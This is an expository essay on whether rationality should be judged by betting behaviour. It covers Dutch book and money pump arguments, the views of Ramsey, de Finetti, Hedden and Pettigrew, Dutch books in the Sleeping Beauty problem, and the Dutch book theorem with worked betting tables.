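# Should rationality be judged by betting behaviour and consistency over time?

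## What it means to judge rationality by bets and results

One tradition in philosophy, economics and probability theory judges whether a belief or preference is rational by what would happen to a person who acted on it. Its two best-known arguments are the Dutch book argument, which concerns beliefs, and the money pump argument, which concerns preferences. Both are pragmatic arguments, in which the reason for calling a state of mind irrational is that acting on it would guarantee a loss.

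The standard example involves two bets. Suppose Ruth is 0.51 confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.51 confident that it will not. Philosophers call these degrees of belief credences and write them as numbers from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A seller offers Ruth a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and she is willing to pay 51 cents for it. Her betting quotient is the price divided by the $1 stake, which is 0.51, the same as her credence. She also pays 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. She has now spent $1.02, but exactly one ticket will pay, so she will lose two cents whatever the weather. *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology, gives this example with an unnamed proposition in place of rain.

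Each purchase looked fine to Ruth when she made it because of its expected value, which is the average worth of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by her credence in each. She has credence 0.51 that the rain ticket will pay $1, and otherwise it pays nothing, so its expected payout is 51 cents, the price she paid. Strictly, outcomes should be measured in utility, a number for how much something is worth to the person, but dollars are a tolerable substitute when the sums are small.

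If Ruth averages her net results instead, weighting a gain of 49 cents by her credence in rain and a loss of 51 cents by her credence in no rain, she gets a loss of about one cent. The two calculations agree only when the two credences add up to 1. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, raises a more general difficulty: if a person violates the basic assumptions of expected-utility theory, that theory can't explain why she takes the bets. He notes that this somewhat weakens the argument, then sets the difficulty aside.

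Ruth's credences are incoherent, meaning they break the axioms of probability, which require credences in a claim and in its denial to add up to 1. The two tickets are a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable given a person's credences but that together lose money whatever happens. A mathematical theorem guarantees that every incoherent set of credences allows a Dutch book.

The seller doesn't need a weather forecast. A seller who knew that tomorrow would be dry could take money from anyone willing to buy rain tickets, but we would learn nothing about the buyer's reasoning from the sale. A person is exploitable in the relevant sense only if someone who knows no more than she does could guarantee her loss. The seller doesn't need to be cunning either. Hájek points out in *Dutch Book Arguments* that a bumbling or even kindly seller could sell Ruth the same two tickets by accident.

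### The four steps

Pragmatic arguments share a form, and Ruth's case fits it:

1. A state of mind. Ruth has credence 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain.
2. The acts it licenses. With those credences she will, or may, or should pay 51 cents for each ticket.
3. A guaranteed shortfall. The two purchases together leave her two cents worse off than buying nothing, in every possible case.
4. A verdict. Her credences are irrational.

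The shortfall can vary with the outcome, as long as there always is one. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019), an essay on this family of arguments, gives the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is both an astrophysicist and a climate activist but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He will buy a bet that pays £100 if she is both for £50, and sell a bet that pays £100 if she is an astrophysicist for £40, which puts him £10 down at once. He stays £10 down if Sarah is both or if she is not an astrophysicist. If she is an astrophysicist but not an activist, he loses another £100.

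The same four steps apply to preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap. After three swaps, she holds what she started with and has less money.

Critics have attacked every step. The first assumes that Ruth's confidence has an exact value, but few people could say whether theirs is 0.51 or 0.53. The second assumes that credences lead to bets, but a person can be confident of something and still refuse to gamble on it. Hájek accepts the theorem in the third step, though he challenges everything around it. But the loss depends on Ruth considering the tickets one at a time. If she considers them together, she will see that she would be paying $1.02 for a guaranteed dollar, and decline. Rabinowicz bases his account on this point and concludes that pragmatic arguments show only that you should keep your beliefs and preferences in order if you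 are going to make your decisions separately. As for the verdict that Ruth is irrational, Hájek separates practical from epistemic irrationality. Credences that would lose Ruth money may or may not be bad as beliefs, and showing that they are takes further argument.

The 2019 essay argues that the second and fourth steps cannot both hold. If having a credence made the matching bets inevitable, a sure loss would count against the credence, but no link that strong exists. If a credence only makes the bets likely, the link is plausible, but the fault may then lie in how the person turns credences into bets. This is harder to answer than an objection to a single premise, because fixing one step undermines the other.

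### Where the idea came from

Using bets to probe belief is much older than the theorem. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), in *The Transcendental Doctrine of Method*, Immanuel Kant calls betting the usual test of whether someone firmly believes a claim or is merely persuaded of it. In his example, a man speaks as if he could not possibly be wrong, but when offered a bet he will risk one ducat and not ten. Kant wrote that, if any experience could settle the question, he would bet everything he had that at least one of the visible planets is inhabited.

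Merle (2025), in *Kant's wager*, observes that a man who refuses the bet shows that he lacks the conviction, but a man who accepts it has not proved that he has it. Kant's bet also differs from Ruth's. Rabinowicz thinks that Kant probably had even-money wagers in mind, where both sides put up the same, growing sum. If so, a man may be reluctant to bet ten ducats partly because losing ten hurts more than winning ten pleases. The modern version keeps the sums small and varies the ratio of price to stake. Kant was also measuring one belief at a time and did not ask whether several beliefs fit together.

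*The subjective theory*, a textbook chapter on this episode, describes how Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently reached that idea in the 1920s. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, and it was published in 1931, the year after he died at 26. He was responding to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who held that probability is a logical relation between propositions and that people can, at least sometimes, perceive this relation. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive any such relation and suspected that nobody else could.

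Ramsey then needed another account of what a number like 0.51 measures. He settled on the extent to which a person is prepared to act on the belief, and proposed using bets to measure it. He rejected strength of feeling as the measure because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted." He thought betting was general enough for the purpose because people bet all their lives, since anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run. He mentioned only in passing that a person who broke the laws of probability could have a book made against him, meaning a set of bets that he would lose whatever happened. He regarded being open to such a loss as a kind of inconsistency.

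De Finetti had a complete exposition ready by April 1928 and published first, in 1930, though later writers mostly cite his 1937 paper. He went further than Ramsey by identifying a person's degree of belief with their betting quotient. He introduced the word "coherent" for credences that allow no Dutch book. He knew that nobody's confidence is exact to the decimal, but he defended exact numbers as a useful fiction, which is a fair reply to the objection about 0.51 and 0.53. In *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, Suppes describes him as holding "a strong form of pragmatism" all his life.

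The name "Dutch book" was in print by 1955, when the mathematician R. Sherman Lehman reported it as bookmakers' slang. Some trace it to seventeenth-century Dutch merchants' reputation for sharp dealing, though Hájek considers this speculative. Economists already had the related idea of arbitrage, a risk-free profit from price differences between markets.

Also in 1955, Donald Davidson and colleagues proposed the money pump argument against circular preferences. Later the philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the betting argument to changes of belief, using bets placed before and after a person learns something. This extension is the boldest, because it implies that a person can be irrational even if their credences are coherent at every moment.

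### Three claims that get run together

Discussions of these arguments often slide between three different ideas about rationality and success.

One view is that being rational just means doing well, so a credence is good if holding it brings good results. This makes rationality depend on odd circumstances. Suppose an eccentric offers Ruth $100 to keep her two credences of 0.51. On this view, her credences become rational as soon as the offer is genuine, although nothing about the weather has changed. The view also gives no reason to single out sure losses. Hájek notes that a person would do better to accept the sure loss of a penny than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. If only results count, accepting the sure loss is the smaller error, yet the Dutch book argument is about sure losses.

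Another idea is that rational people actually end up better off than others. The theorem gives this empirical claim very little support. Ruth may never meet a seller, and if she does, she can refuse to buy. A longer entry in the same encyclopedia, also titled *Dutch Book Arguments*, adds that the bets could run the other way. If someone buys both tickets from Ruth at 51 cents each, she collects $1.02, pays out $1, and gains two cents whatever the weather.

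Coherence also doesn't protect anyone from being wrong. Someone in a desert with credence 0.95 in rain and 0.05 in no rain satisfies the axioms but will lose far more money than Ruth. De Finetti used to have his students post betting quotients on Italian football matches, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, which *The subjective theory* attributes to his knowing more about football than anyone else.

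The remaining, more modest idea is that being open to a guaranteed loss is a sign that something is wrong in a person's mind, whether or not anyone ever collects. On this reading, Ruth's fault shows in the fact that she could work out the loss from her own credences, without any news about the weather. Hájek describes the supposed fault as internal to a person's degrees of belief and discoverable by reasoning alone. The eccentric's $100 is then irrelevant, and so is the buyer who happens to take the other side. This is the version most worth testing, but its defenders still have to say what the fault is and why a financial loss should be a reliable sign of it.

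### The evidentialist alternative

Evidentialists think this inquiry starts in the wrong place, because in their view what a person should believe depends only on her evidence, not on the good or bad effects of holding the belief. They can agree that Ruth has gone wrong, but they would say this is because no evidence could favour both rain over no rain and no rain over rain, and that the two cents are irrelevant. Keynes's theory was similar, since it made the rational degree of belief a matter of the evidence and the same for every rational person. Ramsey and de Finetti instead allowed two reasonable people with the same evidence to differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia's longer entry describes a case in which the two approaches give different advice. Someone must post odds on a complicated statement that she knows to be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but she cannot tell which.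 Any betting quotient strictly between 0 and 1 exposes her to a sure loss, while guessing 0 or 1 gives her a chance of avoiding it. But her evidence supports neither extreme, so an evidentialist will tell her to keep a middling credence even though it exposes her to the loss.

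## From a degree of belief to a price for a bet

Ruth loses two cents because of the prices she pays. The theorem behind her loss concerns only those prices, so an argument against her credences also needs a premise linking a credence of 0.51 to a price of 51 cents. Philosophers have stated this premise in three ways, and most objections to it are stronger against some versions than others.

De Finetti defines a person's credence as their betting quotient, the quotient at which they would as readily sell a ticket as buy one. With stake S and quotient q, the buyer of a ticket on A gains S − qS if A is true and loses qS if it is false. With a $10 stake and a quotient of 0.51, Ruth stands to gain $4.90 or lose $5.10, and she must be equally happy to take the other side. The definition can refer to the bets people actually make or, more plausibly, to the bets they are disposed to make. Rabinowicz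 and Eriksson (2014), in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, consider mainly the dispositional form. Either way, no argument is needed to get from Ruth's credence to her bets, because having the credence amounts to being ready to make them.

A more cautious view is that betting measures credence, much as a balance measures mass. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a chunk of iron would have its mass even if there were no people, but we measure that mass by seeing how the iron behaves on a balance. Raising the price of a ticket until the buyer hesitates would measure belief in the same way. Rabinowicz and Eriksson count the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey among this view's supporters, and arguably Ramsey, who thought the betting method "fundamentally sound" but inexact. They add that de Finetti himself wavered between the two views.

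The third version is about what a person should do. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, calls it Ramsey's Thesis. Suppose a ticket pays S if a claim is true and nothing otherwise, and your credence in the claim is c.

- If the price is below cS, rationality requires you to buy.
- If the price is exactly cS, rationality permits you to buy and permits you to refuse.
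- If the price is above cS, rationality requires you to refuse.

Pettigrew lets prices and stakes be negative, so the same clauses cover selling. *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, by Lopez-Wild, quotes a shorter premise from Pettigrew's 2020 book on Dutch book arguments, that you may pay any price up to and including cS and must pay any price below it. So Ruth may refuse the tickets at 51 cents each, but if the seller asks 50.5 cents each, she must buy both and pay $1.01 for a certain dollar.

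### Money and temperament

Pettigrew assumes that you are neutral about risk and that each extra pound is worth as much to you as the last, though he says neither assumption is realistic. The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli suggested that the value of owning n units of money is the logarithm of n, so that doubling your wealth always adds the same amount of value. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise that shows how this affects betting prices. You own £1, your credence in rain is 1/2, and you can pay 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. By the simple rule, the ticket is worth 50p and you should buy it. On Bernoulli's scale, your present £1 is worth 0. Buying the ticket leaves you with £1.60 if it rains, which is worth about 0.47, or 60p if it doesn't, which is worth about −0.51. The average is −0.02, so you should decline. A bookie who assumed you were following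 the simple rule would conclude from your refusal that your credence in rain was below 0.4.

A betting quotient can also be higher than the bettor's degree of belief. The same textbook describes someone with £1.50 who needs £1.70 for the bus and faces a 50-minute walk in the rain. A stranger offers to take the £1.50, toss a coin and pay £1.70 on heads. Accepting is sensible, since £1.50 won't cover the fare, but the betting quotient is about 0.88 (£1.50/£1.70) on an event with a probability of 1/2.

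The standard remedy is to keep the sums small, but Rabinowicz trusts money to track utility only when the amounts are neither too high nor too low. The lower limit matters because few people will think hard about a ticket for a penny. A person who finds gambling distasteful may also refuse a bet of any size. Ramsey noted that someone may be especially eager or reluctant to bet because he enjoys or dislikes excitement.

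A person who never bets is a serious problem for de Finetti's definition, which implies that she has no credences. She is much less of a problem for Jeffrey's view, because betting can measure credences in some situations and not in others, just as a thermometer is reliable only within a certain range of temperatures. We can keep Pettigrew's premise if we add "other things being equal", provided that someone can say what the other things are.

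### Two prices instead of one

De Finetti's definition also needs a single price at which a person would either buy or sell a bet. A cautious person may have two prices. If she is about half confident of A, she might pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true, but refuse to sell one for less than 60 cents. Her behaviour then narrows her degree of belief only to a range between 0.4 and 0.6, and gives no reason to choose 0.5 over 0.45.

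There can be good reasons for the gap. If a stranger is keen to sell you a ticket on A, you may suspect he knows A is false, and if he is keen to buy one, you may suspect he knows it is true. Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that there may then be no quotient at which you would take both sides. They also describe a bookie who makes you agree to take either side and only then tells you which one you have. His offer is no evidence for or against A, so your credence doesn't change, but you would still be unwise to accept a price that matches it. The usual stipulation that the bookie knows no more than you do helps only if you believe it.

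A gap also protects people from the consequences of incoherence. If Ruth kept a margin of ten cents, she would pay at most 41 cents for each ticket. Together, the two tickets would cost her at most 82 cents and pay a dollar.

### Bets that change what they measure

Rabinowicz and Eriksson think there is a deeper problem, which would remain even if everyone liked betting and valued every extra pound equally. Making a bet, or merely getting the chance to make one, can change how likely the claim being bet on is. In one of their examples, which comes from Hájek, you are fairly confident that you will fall asleep tonight, but if you had money on it you might lie awake trying. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a simpler case. Suppose you are quite confident that you will not buy any bets today. You should still not pay even 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if you buy no bets today, because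 buying the ticket makes it worthless.

Ramsey saw this difficulty too. He compared it to measuring electric intensity by introducing a charge, when the charge changes the distribution to be measured.

Betting prices are an especially awkward measure of a person's beliefs about her own actions. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that her readiness to bet on her own act depends on how much she stands to gain and not on the odds. Suppose she values an evening at home at $10 and an evening at the cinema at $8. A ticket that pays out if she goes to the cinema is worth buying whenever the payout exceeds the ticket's price by more than $2, because she can buy it and then go.

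- If the ticket costs $1 and pays $2, she can make sure of a $1 gain by going. That brings the cinema up to $9, so she stays at home and doesn't buy.
- If the ticket costs $5 and pays $10, the gain is $5 and the cinema is now worth $13. She buys the ticket and goes.

The quotient is 0.5 both times, yet she accepts one bet and refuses the other. She would also pay $90 for a ticket that pays $100 if she does something she had no intention of doing, a quotient of 0.9. Some defenders of the betting view, including Spohn, concluded that people have no credences about the acts they are currently deciding on. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the argument, if it works, covers all of a person's future actions, and that people plainly do have degrees of confidence about what they will do next month.

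Accepting a bet can also be evidence about the claim without affecting whether it is true. If you think you are not a gambler and then accept a bet on that claim, your acceptance is evidence that you are one. Evidential decision theorists would take this into account in advance, because they judge an act by how good the news would be that you had performed it. Causal decision theorists would ignore it, because they judge an act only by what it would bring about. Rabinowicz and Eriksson accept that a causal theorist will reject this example, but they keep the ones in which the bet affects the outcome or the offer is informative before you decide.

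On their account, the price you should pay for a bet on A depends, roughly, on your credence that A would be true if you made the bet, given that you have the opportunity to make it. This equals your ordinary credence in A only when neither the bet nor the opportunity makes any difference to A. The comparison with a thermometer is little help here. There is no fixed range of claims for which betting gives a reliable reading, because a bookie might have inside information about any subject.

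Defenders can compare credences to a wire that would conduct electricity if touching it didn't trip a circuit-breaker. On this view, the disposition to bet at 0.5 is real, although offering the bet destroys it. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive, but they doubt that a disposition exists if its own trigger usually interferes with it. Alternatively, defenders can imagine a double in another world who shares all your beliefs and bets on events in this one, so her bets can't keep you awake. But she can still learn something from being offered a bet, and we can only tell how to construct her if we already know your credences, so the bets explain nothing.

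This seems right as an objection to de Finetti's definition. It is much weaker against Pettigrew's premise, because that premise is about what a person with a given credence ought to pay. Ruth's bets are about tomorrow's weather, which doesn't depend on what she buys.

### Hedden's objection

A defender can avoid the problems so far by assuming small sums, no feelings about gambling, a bookie with no special knowledge and a topic that betting cannot affect. Brian Hedden's 2013 objection applies even under these assumptions. Suppose your credences in A and not-A are both 0.3, so they add up to only 0.6. By the simple rule, a $1 ticket on either is worth 30 cents to you. You would therefore sell both tickets for a total of 60 cents and pay out a dollar whether or not A is true, for a certain loss of 40 cents.

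Hedden asks why anyone should follow the simple rule. We already have a general theory of how credences guide action, which is to choose the option with the highest expected value, and that theory should cover bets along with everything else. Let x be the price of a ticket on A. If you buy it, you gain 1 − x if A is true and lose x if it is false. Weighting each result by your credence gives

0.3(1 − x) − 0.3x = 0.3 − 0.6x,

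which is zero when x is 0.50. You should buy below 50 cents and sell above it, and the same goes for the ticket on not-A. Two tickets at 50 cents cost $1 and pay $1, so there is no sure loss. As with Ruth's two calculations, the methods disagree, here because averaging net results gives the price a total weight of only 0.6.

In general, the most you should pay for a $1 ticket on A is your credence in A divided by the sum of your credences in A and not-A. That equals your credence in A only if the two credences already add up to 1, which is part of what the Dutch book argument is supposed to prove. Ruth also avoids the Dutch book, because the most she should pay is 0.51 divided by 1.02, or 50 cents, rather than 51 cents.

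De Finetti's answer is that credences are betting quotients by definition, so a person whose quotient for A is 0.50 has a credence of 0.50, and nobody can have credences of 0.3 and 0.3 with 50-cent prices. But a definition that ties belief to betting and leaves the rest of a person's choices to a different rule looks arbitrary. It also faces all the objections about people who won't bet.

Pettigrew admits that Hedden's method sometimes gives the better advice. If your credence is 0.99 in a claim and 0.99 in its negation, the simple rule requires you to pay £98 for a £100 ticket on the claim, which risks £98 to gain £2 when you are equally confident of both outcomes. Under Hedden's method you would pay at most £50. But Pettigrew also gives a case that favours the simple rule. Dima and Esther both have credence 0 that it will not rain, but Dima's credence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99.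 On Hedden's method the possibility of no rain has no weight for either of them, so both must pay anything up to £100 for a £100 ticket on rain. Surely Dima may refuse to pay £99, since she thinks rain only 1% likely.

Expected value can even give conflicting advice to an incoherent person. Pettigrew imagines Cináed, who must pay £4 either for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains or for one that pays £10 if it doesn't. His credence in rain is 0.6 and in no rain 0.4. He also has credences of 0.2 in rain with wind, 0.2 in rain without wind, and 0.3 in each of the two dry possibilities. If he considers only rain and no rain, the rain ticket has an expected gain of £2 and the other ticket has none. If he considers the four finer possibilities, the expected gains are reversed. Hedden responds that such credences are irrational and the method is fine. Pettigrew concludes, more mildly, that an incoherent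 person may follow either the simple rule or the expected-value rule. He then has to strengthen the final step of the argument, so that credences are irrational if they merely permit a sure loss. He thinks anyone who condemns credences that require a sure loss will accept this.

Pettigrew also has a reply for people who insist on expected value alone. A sure loss is bad, he says, because another available option (not betting) is better in every possible case. An incoherent person can choose an option that is worse in every case without placing any bets. Suppose you have credence 0.3 in A, 0.3 in not-A, and 1 in the claim that one or the other is true. Someone offers you a choice between a certain $6 and a prize that pays $9 if A and $8 if not-A. You value the $6 at 1 × 6 = 6 and the prize at 0.3 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.10, so you take the $6, although the prize would have paid at least $8. This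 example uses Pettigrew's method with new numbers. He proves that a person who maximizes expected value is sure to avoid such choices only if her credences are a coherent set multiplied by some constant between 0 and 1.

That leaves one kind of incoherent person unharmed. If you have credence 0.3 in A, 0.3 in not-A and 0.6 in "A or not-A", your credences are a coherent set multiplied by 0.6, and choosing by expected value never leads you to a worse option. To show that you can still lose money, Pettigrew goes back to Dima. He argues that the simple rule is right when your credence in a claim's negation is 0. Your credence in "neither A nor not-A" is 0, so by the simple rule you will sell a £100 ticket on "A or not-A" for a little over £60 and lose nearly £40 for certain.

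This is a good repair, but it has a drawback. Most of the original conclusion now rests on choices in general instead of bets, but the requirement that credences in a claim and its negation add up to exactly 1, and not to some smaller fixed total, rests on a judgment about what Dima may refuse. Pettigrew's argument gives a person who doesn't share that judgment no reason to move from 0.6 to 1.

### Offers that depend on the answer

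In other cases a person's credences are coherent, but she still shouldn't bet in line with them. Bradley and Leitgeb begin *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006) with a case that doesn't quite show this. A bookie tosses a fair coin and offers you a bet on heads only if it has landed tails. You should refuse, but your refusal fits your credence, because you can infer from the offer that the coin landed tails. They needed a case in which the offer depends on the result but you can't infer the result from the offer.

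In their Forgery case, the bookie offers you a bet on heads whichever way the coin lands. If it has landed heads, someone has swapped all the money, yours and the bookie's, for perfect forgeries. You know about the arrangement but can't tell whether the money has been swapped. Your credence in heads stays at 1/2, since the offer looks the same either way. But if you bet $10, you either lose ten real dollars or win only worthless money, so you should refuse at any odds.

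Their second case, Hallucination, has two offers. If the coin lands tails, you get two real offers, one after the other, of an even-odds bet on heads. If it lands heads, one offer is real and you hallucinate the other, and you can't tell which is which. Bradley and Leitgeb give each of four possibilities a credence of 1/4: tails and the first real offer, tails and the second real offer, heads and a real offer, and heads and a hallucinated one. With a stake of s on each side, the expected result of accepting is

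−s/4 − s/4 + s/4 + 0 = −s/4.

You should turn the bet down while remaining 50% confident of heads.

Bradley and Leitgeb therefore add a condition: the link between belief and betting fails if the size or existence of the bet is connected to the outcome in a way the person is unaware of. Rabinowicz and Eriksson think this concedes too little. In their view, even the simple case, where the offer reveals the outcome, is a problem for anyone who wants to measure credences with bets. The bet is supposed to measure the credence you had before the offer, but the offer has already changed it.

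### Sleeping Beauty

Bradley and Leitgeb designed Hallucination with the Sleeping Beauty problem in mind. In that problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug removes her memory of Monday in between. She knows all this, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

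"Halfers", among them David Lewis, answer 1/2, because she was certain to wake however the coin landed and so learns nothing about it by waking. "Thirders", among them the philosopher Adam Elga, answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock tried to settle the matter with a Dutch book. His bookie sleeps, wakes and forgets along with Beauty, so he never knows more than she does. On Sunday he offers her a $15 bet against heads at even odds, and at each waking he offers her a $10 bet on heads at even odds. If she is a halfer, she considers each bet fair when he offers it.

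| Coin | Sunday bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$15 | +$10 (one waking) | −$5 |
| Tails | +$15 | −$10 and −$10 (two wakings) | −$5 |

Suppose instead that her credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday and 1/3 whenever she wakes. On waking, she refuses to bet on heads at even odds, since a $10 bet has an expected result of 10/3 − 20/3, a loss of $3.33. She will risk $10 only if she can win at least $20. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 on the Sunday bet and wins $20 on the waking bet, finishing $5 up. If it lands tails, she wins $15 on the Sunday bet and loses $10 at each of two wakings, finishing $5 down. No other amounts guarantee the bookie a profit. If she bets y on Sunday and x at each waking, her total is 2x − y on heads and y − 2x on tails, and these can't both be negative. Hitchcock concluded that Beauty ought to have a credence of 1/3 in heads when she wakes.

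Bradley and Leitgeb accept the sums but not the conclusion. They say Beauty should bet as if her credence in heads were 1/3 but keep it at 1/2. She is offered a bet on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails, so a bet on heads made then always loses. The Monday bet is fair, the Tuesday bet is bad, and she can't tell which one she is facing. They say this case is a small step from Hallucination, because they only replace the hallucination with sleep and add the memory loss.

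The step is bigger than it looks, because Beauty is awake and knows that her offer is real. In Hallucination, you have credence 1/4 that the present offer is unreal, which makes each bet a bad one on its own. A halfer has credence 1/2 in heads, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday, so a $10 bet on heads at even odds has an expected result of $5 − $2.50 − $2.50, or zero, and looks fair to her on its own. A thirder will add that if you learned in Hallucination that the present offer was real, you would rule out one of four equal possibilities and your credence in heads would drop to 1/3. Halfers can reply that sleeping through Tuesday was never one of Beauty's possible experiences, so she has nothing to rule out when she wakes.

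### One waking as evidence about the other

So to refuse the waking bets, a halfer must think about both wakings together, and whether she may do so depends on how she regards her own choice. According to Rabinowicz and Eriksson, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010) suggest that Bradley and Leitgeb's argument tacitly assumes evidential decision theory. Rachael Briggs worked out the possibilities, building on an idea of Frank Arntzenius, and Zhang (2026) sets out the calculations in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*.

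If Beauty is a halfer who reasons evidentially, she treats accepting the bet now as strong evidence that she accepts it twice if the coin landed tails, because whatever inclines her to accept now would incline her to accept at the other waking too. She therefore expects to lose $5 by accepting (1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5), so she refuses and the bookie gets nothing.

A halfer who reasons causally sees it differently. Her choice now has no effect on what she does at the other waking, because the drug cuts every link between them. Let p be her credence that she accepts at the other waking, if there is one. If she accepts now, she expects

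1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × [p × (−20) + (1 − p) × (−10)] = −5p.

If she refuses now, she expects 1/2 × p × (−10), which is also −5p. The two values are equal for every p, so she is indifferent between accepting and refusing. In Pettigrew's terms, rationality permits her to accept but doesn't require it. To break the tie, Briggs's version of the book adds a small sweetener to every bet. With ten cents added to each waking bet, accepting is better by exactly ten cents, so she accepts every time. If the bookie also adds 20 cents to her Sunday result on heads and 10 cents on tails, she finishes $4.70 down either way.

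Thirders have the opposite problem. Briggs constructed a second book, in which Beauty's Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. Her bet at each waking loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails, so she loses $5 in total either way. A thirder who reasons evidentially counts both winning bets on tails and expects 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10, which is zero, so a small extra payment is enough to make her accept. She has in effect counted the second waking twice, once by raising her credence in tails and again by doubling the winnings. A thirder who reasons causally counts only the $5 from her current bet, expects to lose $3.33, and refuses.

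The table gives the value each kind of Beauty puts on accepting a waking bet, compared with refusing it, before any sweetener. Where the value is zero, she will take the bet once the sweetener is added.

| Credence in heads | How she reasons | Hitchcock's waking bet | Briggs's waking bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | causally | $0 | −$7.50 |
| 1/2 | evidentially | −$5 | −$5 |
| 1/3 | causally | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
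| 1/3 | evidentially | −$10 | $0 |

So the two books rule out two combinations, and a halfer who reasons evidentially is as safe from them as a thirder who reasons causally. To get from the bets to a credence, we would first have to know which kind of reasoning is correct, and the bets don't show that. An online essay, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, firmly favours causal reasoning. It considers a waking bet that wins $60 on heads and costs $80 in all on tails, and agrees that the bet's expected value for an evidential halfer is −$10. But the essay says this figure is only the news value of betting, and that a rational person should look at what her decision might cause.

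As *Bayesian Beauty* notes, halfers often accept that Beauty should not bet at the odds that reflect her beliefs. This keeps her safe, but it casts doubt on the idea that credences can be read as betting odds in general. The thirder can keep the link between credences and betting odds, as long as she reasons causally. This favours 1/3 only for someone who already thinks the link should hold in such an unusual case.

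### A recent defence of 1/2

Zhang, a physicist at Oxford, argues that 1/2 is the only correct answer. Part of the argument doesn't depend on betting. Zhang says that thirders who count wakings mistake the weight of an event for its probability. If you win 1 on heads and 2 on tails, a third of your long-run winnings come from heads, but that doesn't make the probability of heads 1/3.

Zhang also rejects Elga's best-known argument for 1/3. Elga imagines that the experimenters wake Beauty on Monday before they toss the coin, since they need the result only on Monday night. If they tell her that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and still untossed. Elga claims that the same holds in the original story, and combining this with the equal chances of Monday and Tuesday after tails gives 1/3. Zhang answers that in Elga's version Beauty also knows that the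 toss hasn't happened. In the original version, where the coin landed on Sunday, Zhang holds that her credence in heads on learning that it is Monday should be 2/3. This is consistent but hard to accept, because her credence then depends on when the coin is tossed, although the timing makes no difference to anything she experiences.

On the bets, Zhang accepts Briggs's analysis and argues that causal reasoning is out of place here, which would leave the evidential halfer as the winner. There are three objections to causal reasoning, none of them very strong:

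- Causal decision theory is normally for cases in which the other factors are already fixed, but on Monday Beauty's Tuesday choice still lies ahead. A causal theorist can reply that what matters is whether her present choice affects it, and the drug makes sure that it doesn't.
- A causal halfer may expect to lose whether she accepts or refuses, so she should refuse to take part in the experiment, or stop it when she first hears about the waking bets. But anyone can escape any Dutch book by declining to play, and Ruth could do the same.
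- If the experimenters woke Beauty 100 times after tails, a causal halfer would go on accepting and lose far more. She would, but a causal thirder in that story would have a credence of 1/101 in heads and would refuse at once. The example counts against combining 1/2 with causal reasoning, and a thirder would say that the 1/2 is to blame.

Evidential reasoning doesn't always protect against a sure loss either, because in one variant of the problem a bookie can guarantee a loss for evidential halfers and thirders alike. This assumes that a reasoner's choice at one waking is evidence of what she would do at another, where her information is different but symmetrical. An evidential halfer who rejects that assumption avoids the guaranteed loss, but she then has to explain why her choice is evidence about one waking and not about the other.

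## From inconsistent prices to a guaranteed loss

Suppose a person prices tickets at her credences, though there are doubts about whether she should. If those prices break the axioms of probability, there is a Dutch book against her, which is a set of bets at her own prices that together guarantee her a loss. The proof shows how to find these bets.

### The axioms and the losing bets

Write P(A) for a person's credence in a claim A. The axioms are:

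1. **Non-negativity.** No credence is below zero: P(A) ≥ 0.
2. **Normalization.** A tautology, which is a claim that is true by its logical form alone, such as "it will rain or it won't", has credence 1: P(T) = 1.
3. **Finite additivity.** If A and B can't both be true, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two credences: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

By the Dutch book theorem, if a set of betting quotients breaks any of these axioms, some set of bets at those quotients loses money in every possible case. Hájek proves it one axiom at a time, using $1 stakes and assuming you will either buy or sell at your quotient.

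If your quotient for A is −0.10, selling a ticket on A at that price means paying someone 10 cents to take it. You lose 10 cents if A is false and $1.10 if A is true.

Suppose your quotient for a tautology is 0.90. You will accept 90 cents for a ticket that is certain to cost you a dollar. If your quotient is 1.05, you will pay $1.05 for a ticket that is certain to bring in a dollar.

The bets that exploit a violation of additivity involve three tickets. Suppose a football team can win, draw or lose its next match, and your quotients are 0.40 for a win, 0.30 for a draw and 0.60 for "win or draw". A bookie sells you the win ticket and the draw ticket, and buys a "win or draw" ticket from you.

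| Result | Win ticket, bought at 40¢ | Draw ticket, bought at 30¢ | "Win or draw" ticket, sold at 60¢ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win | +60¢ | −30¢ | −40¢ | −10¢ |
| Draw | −40¢ | +70¢ | −40¢ | −10¢ |
| Defeat | −40¢ | −30¢ | +60¢ | −10¢ |

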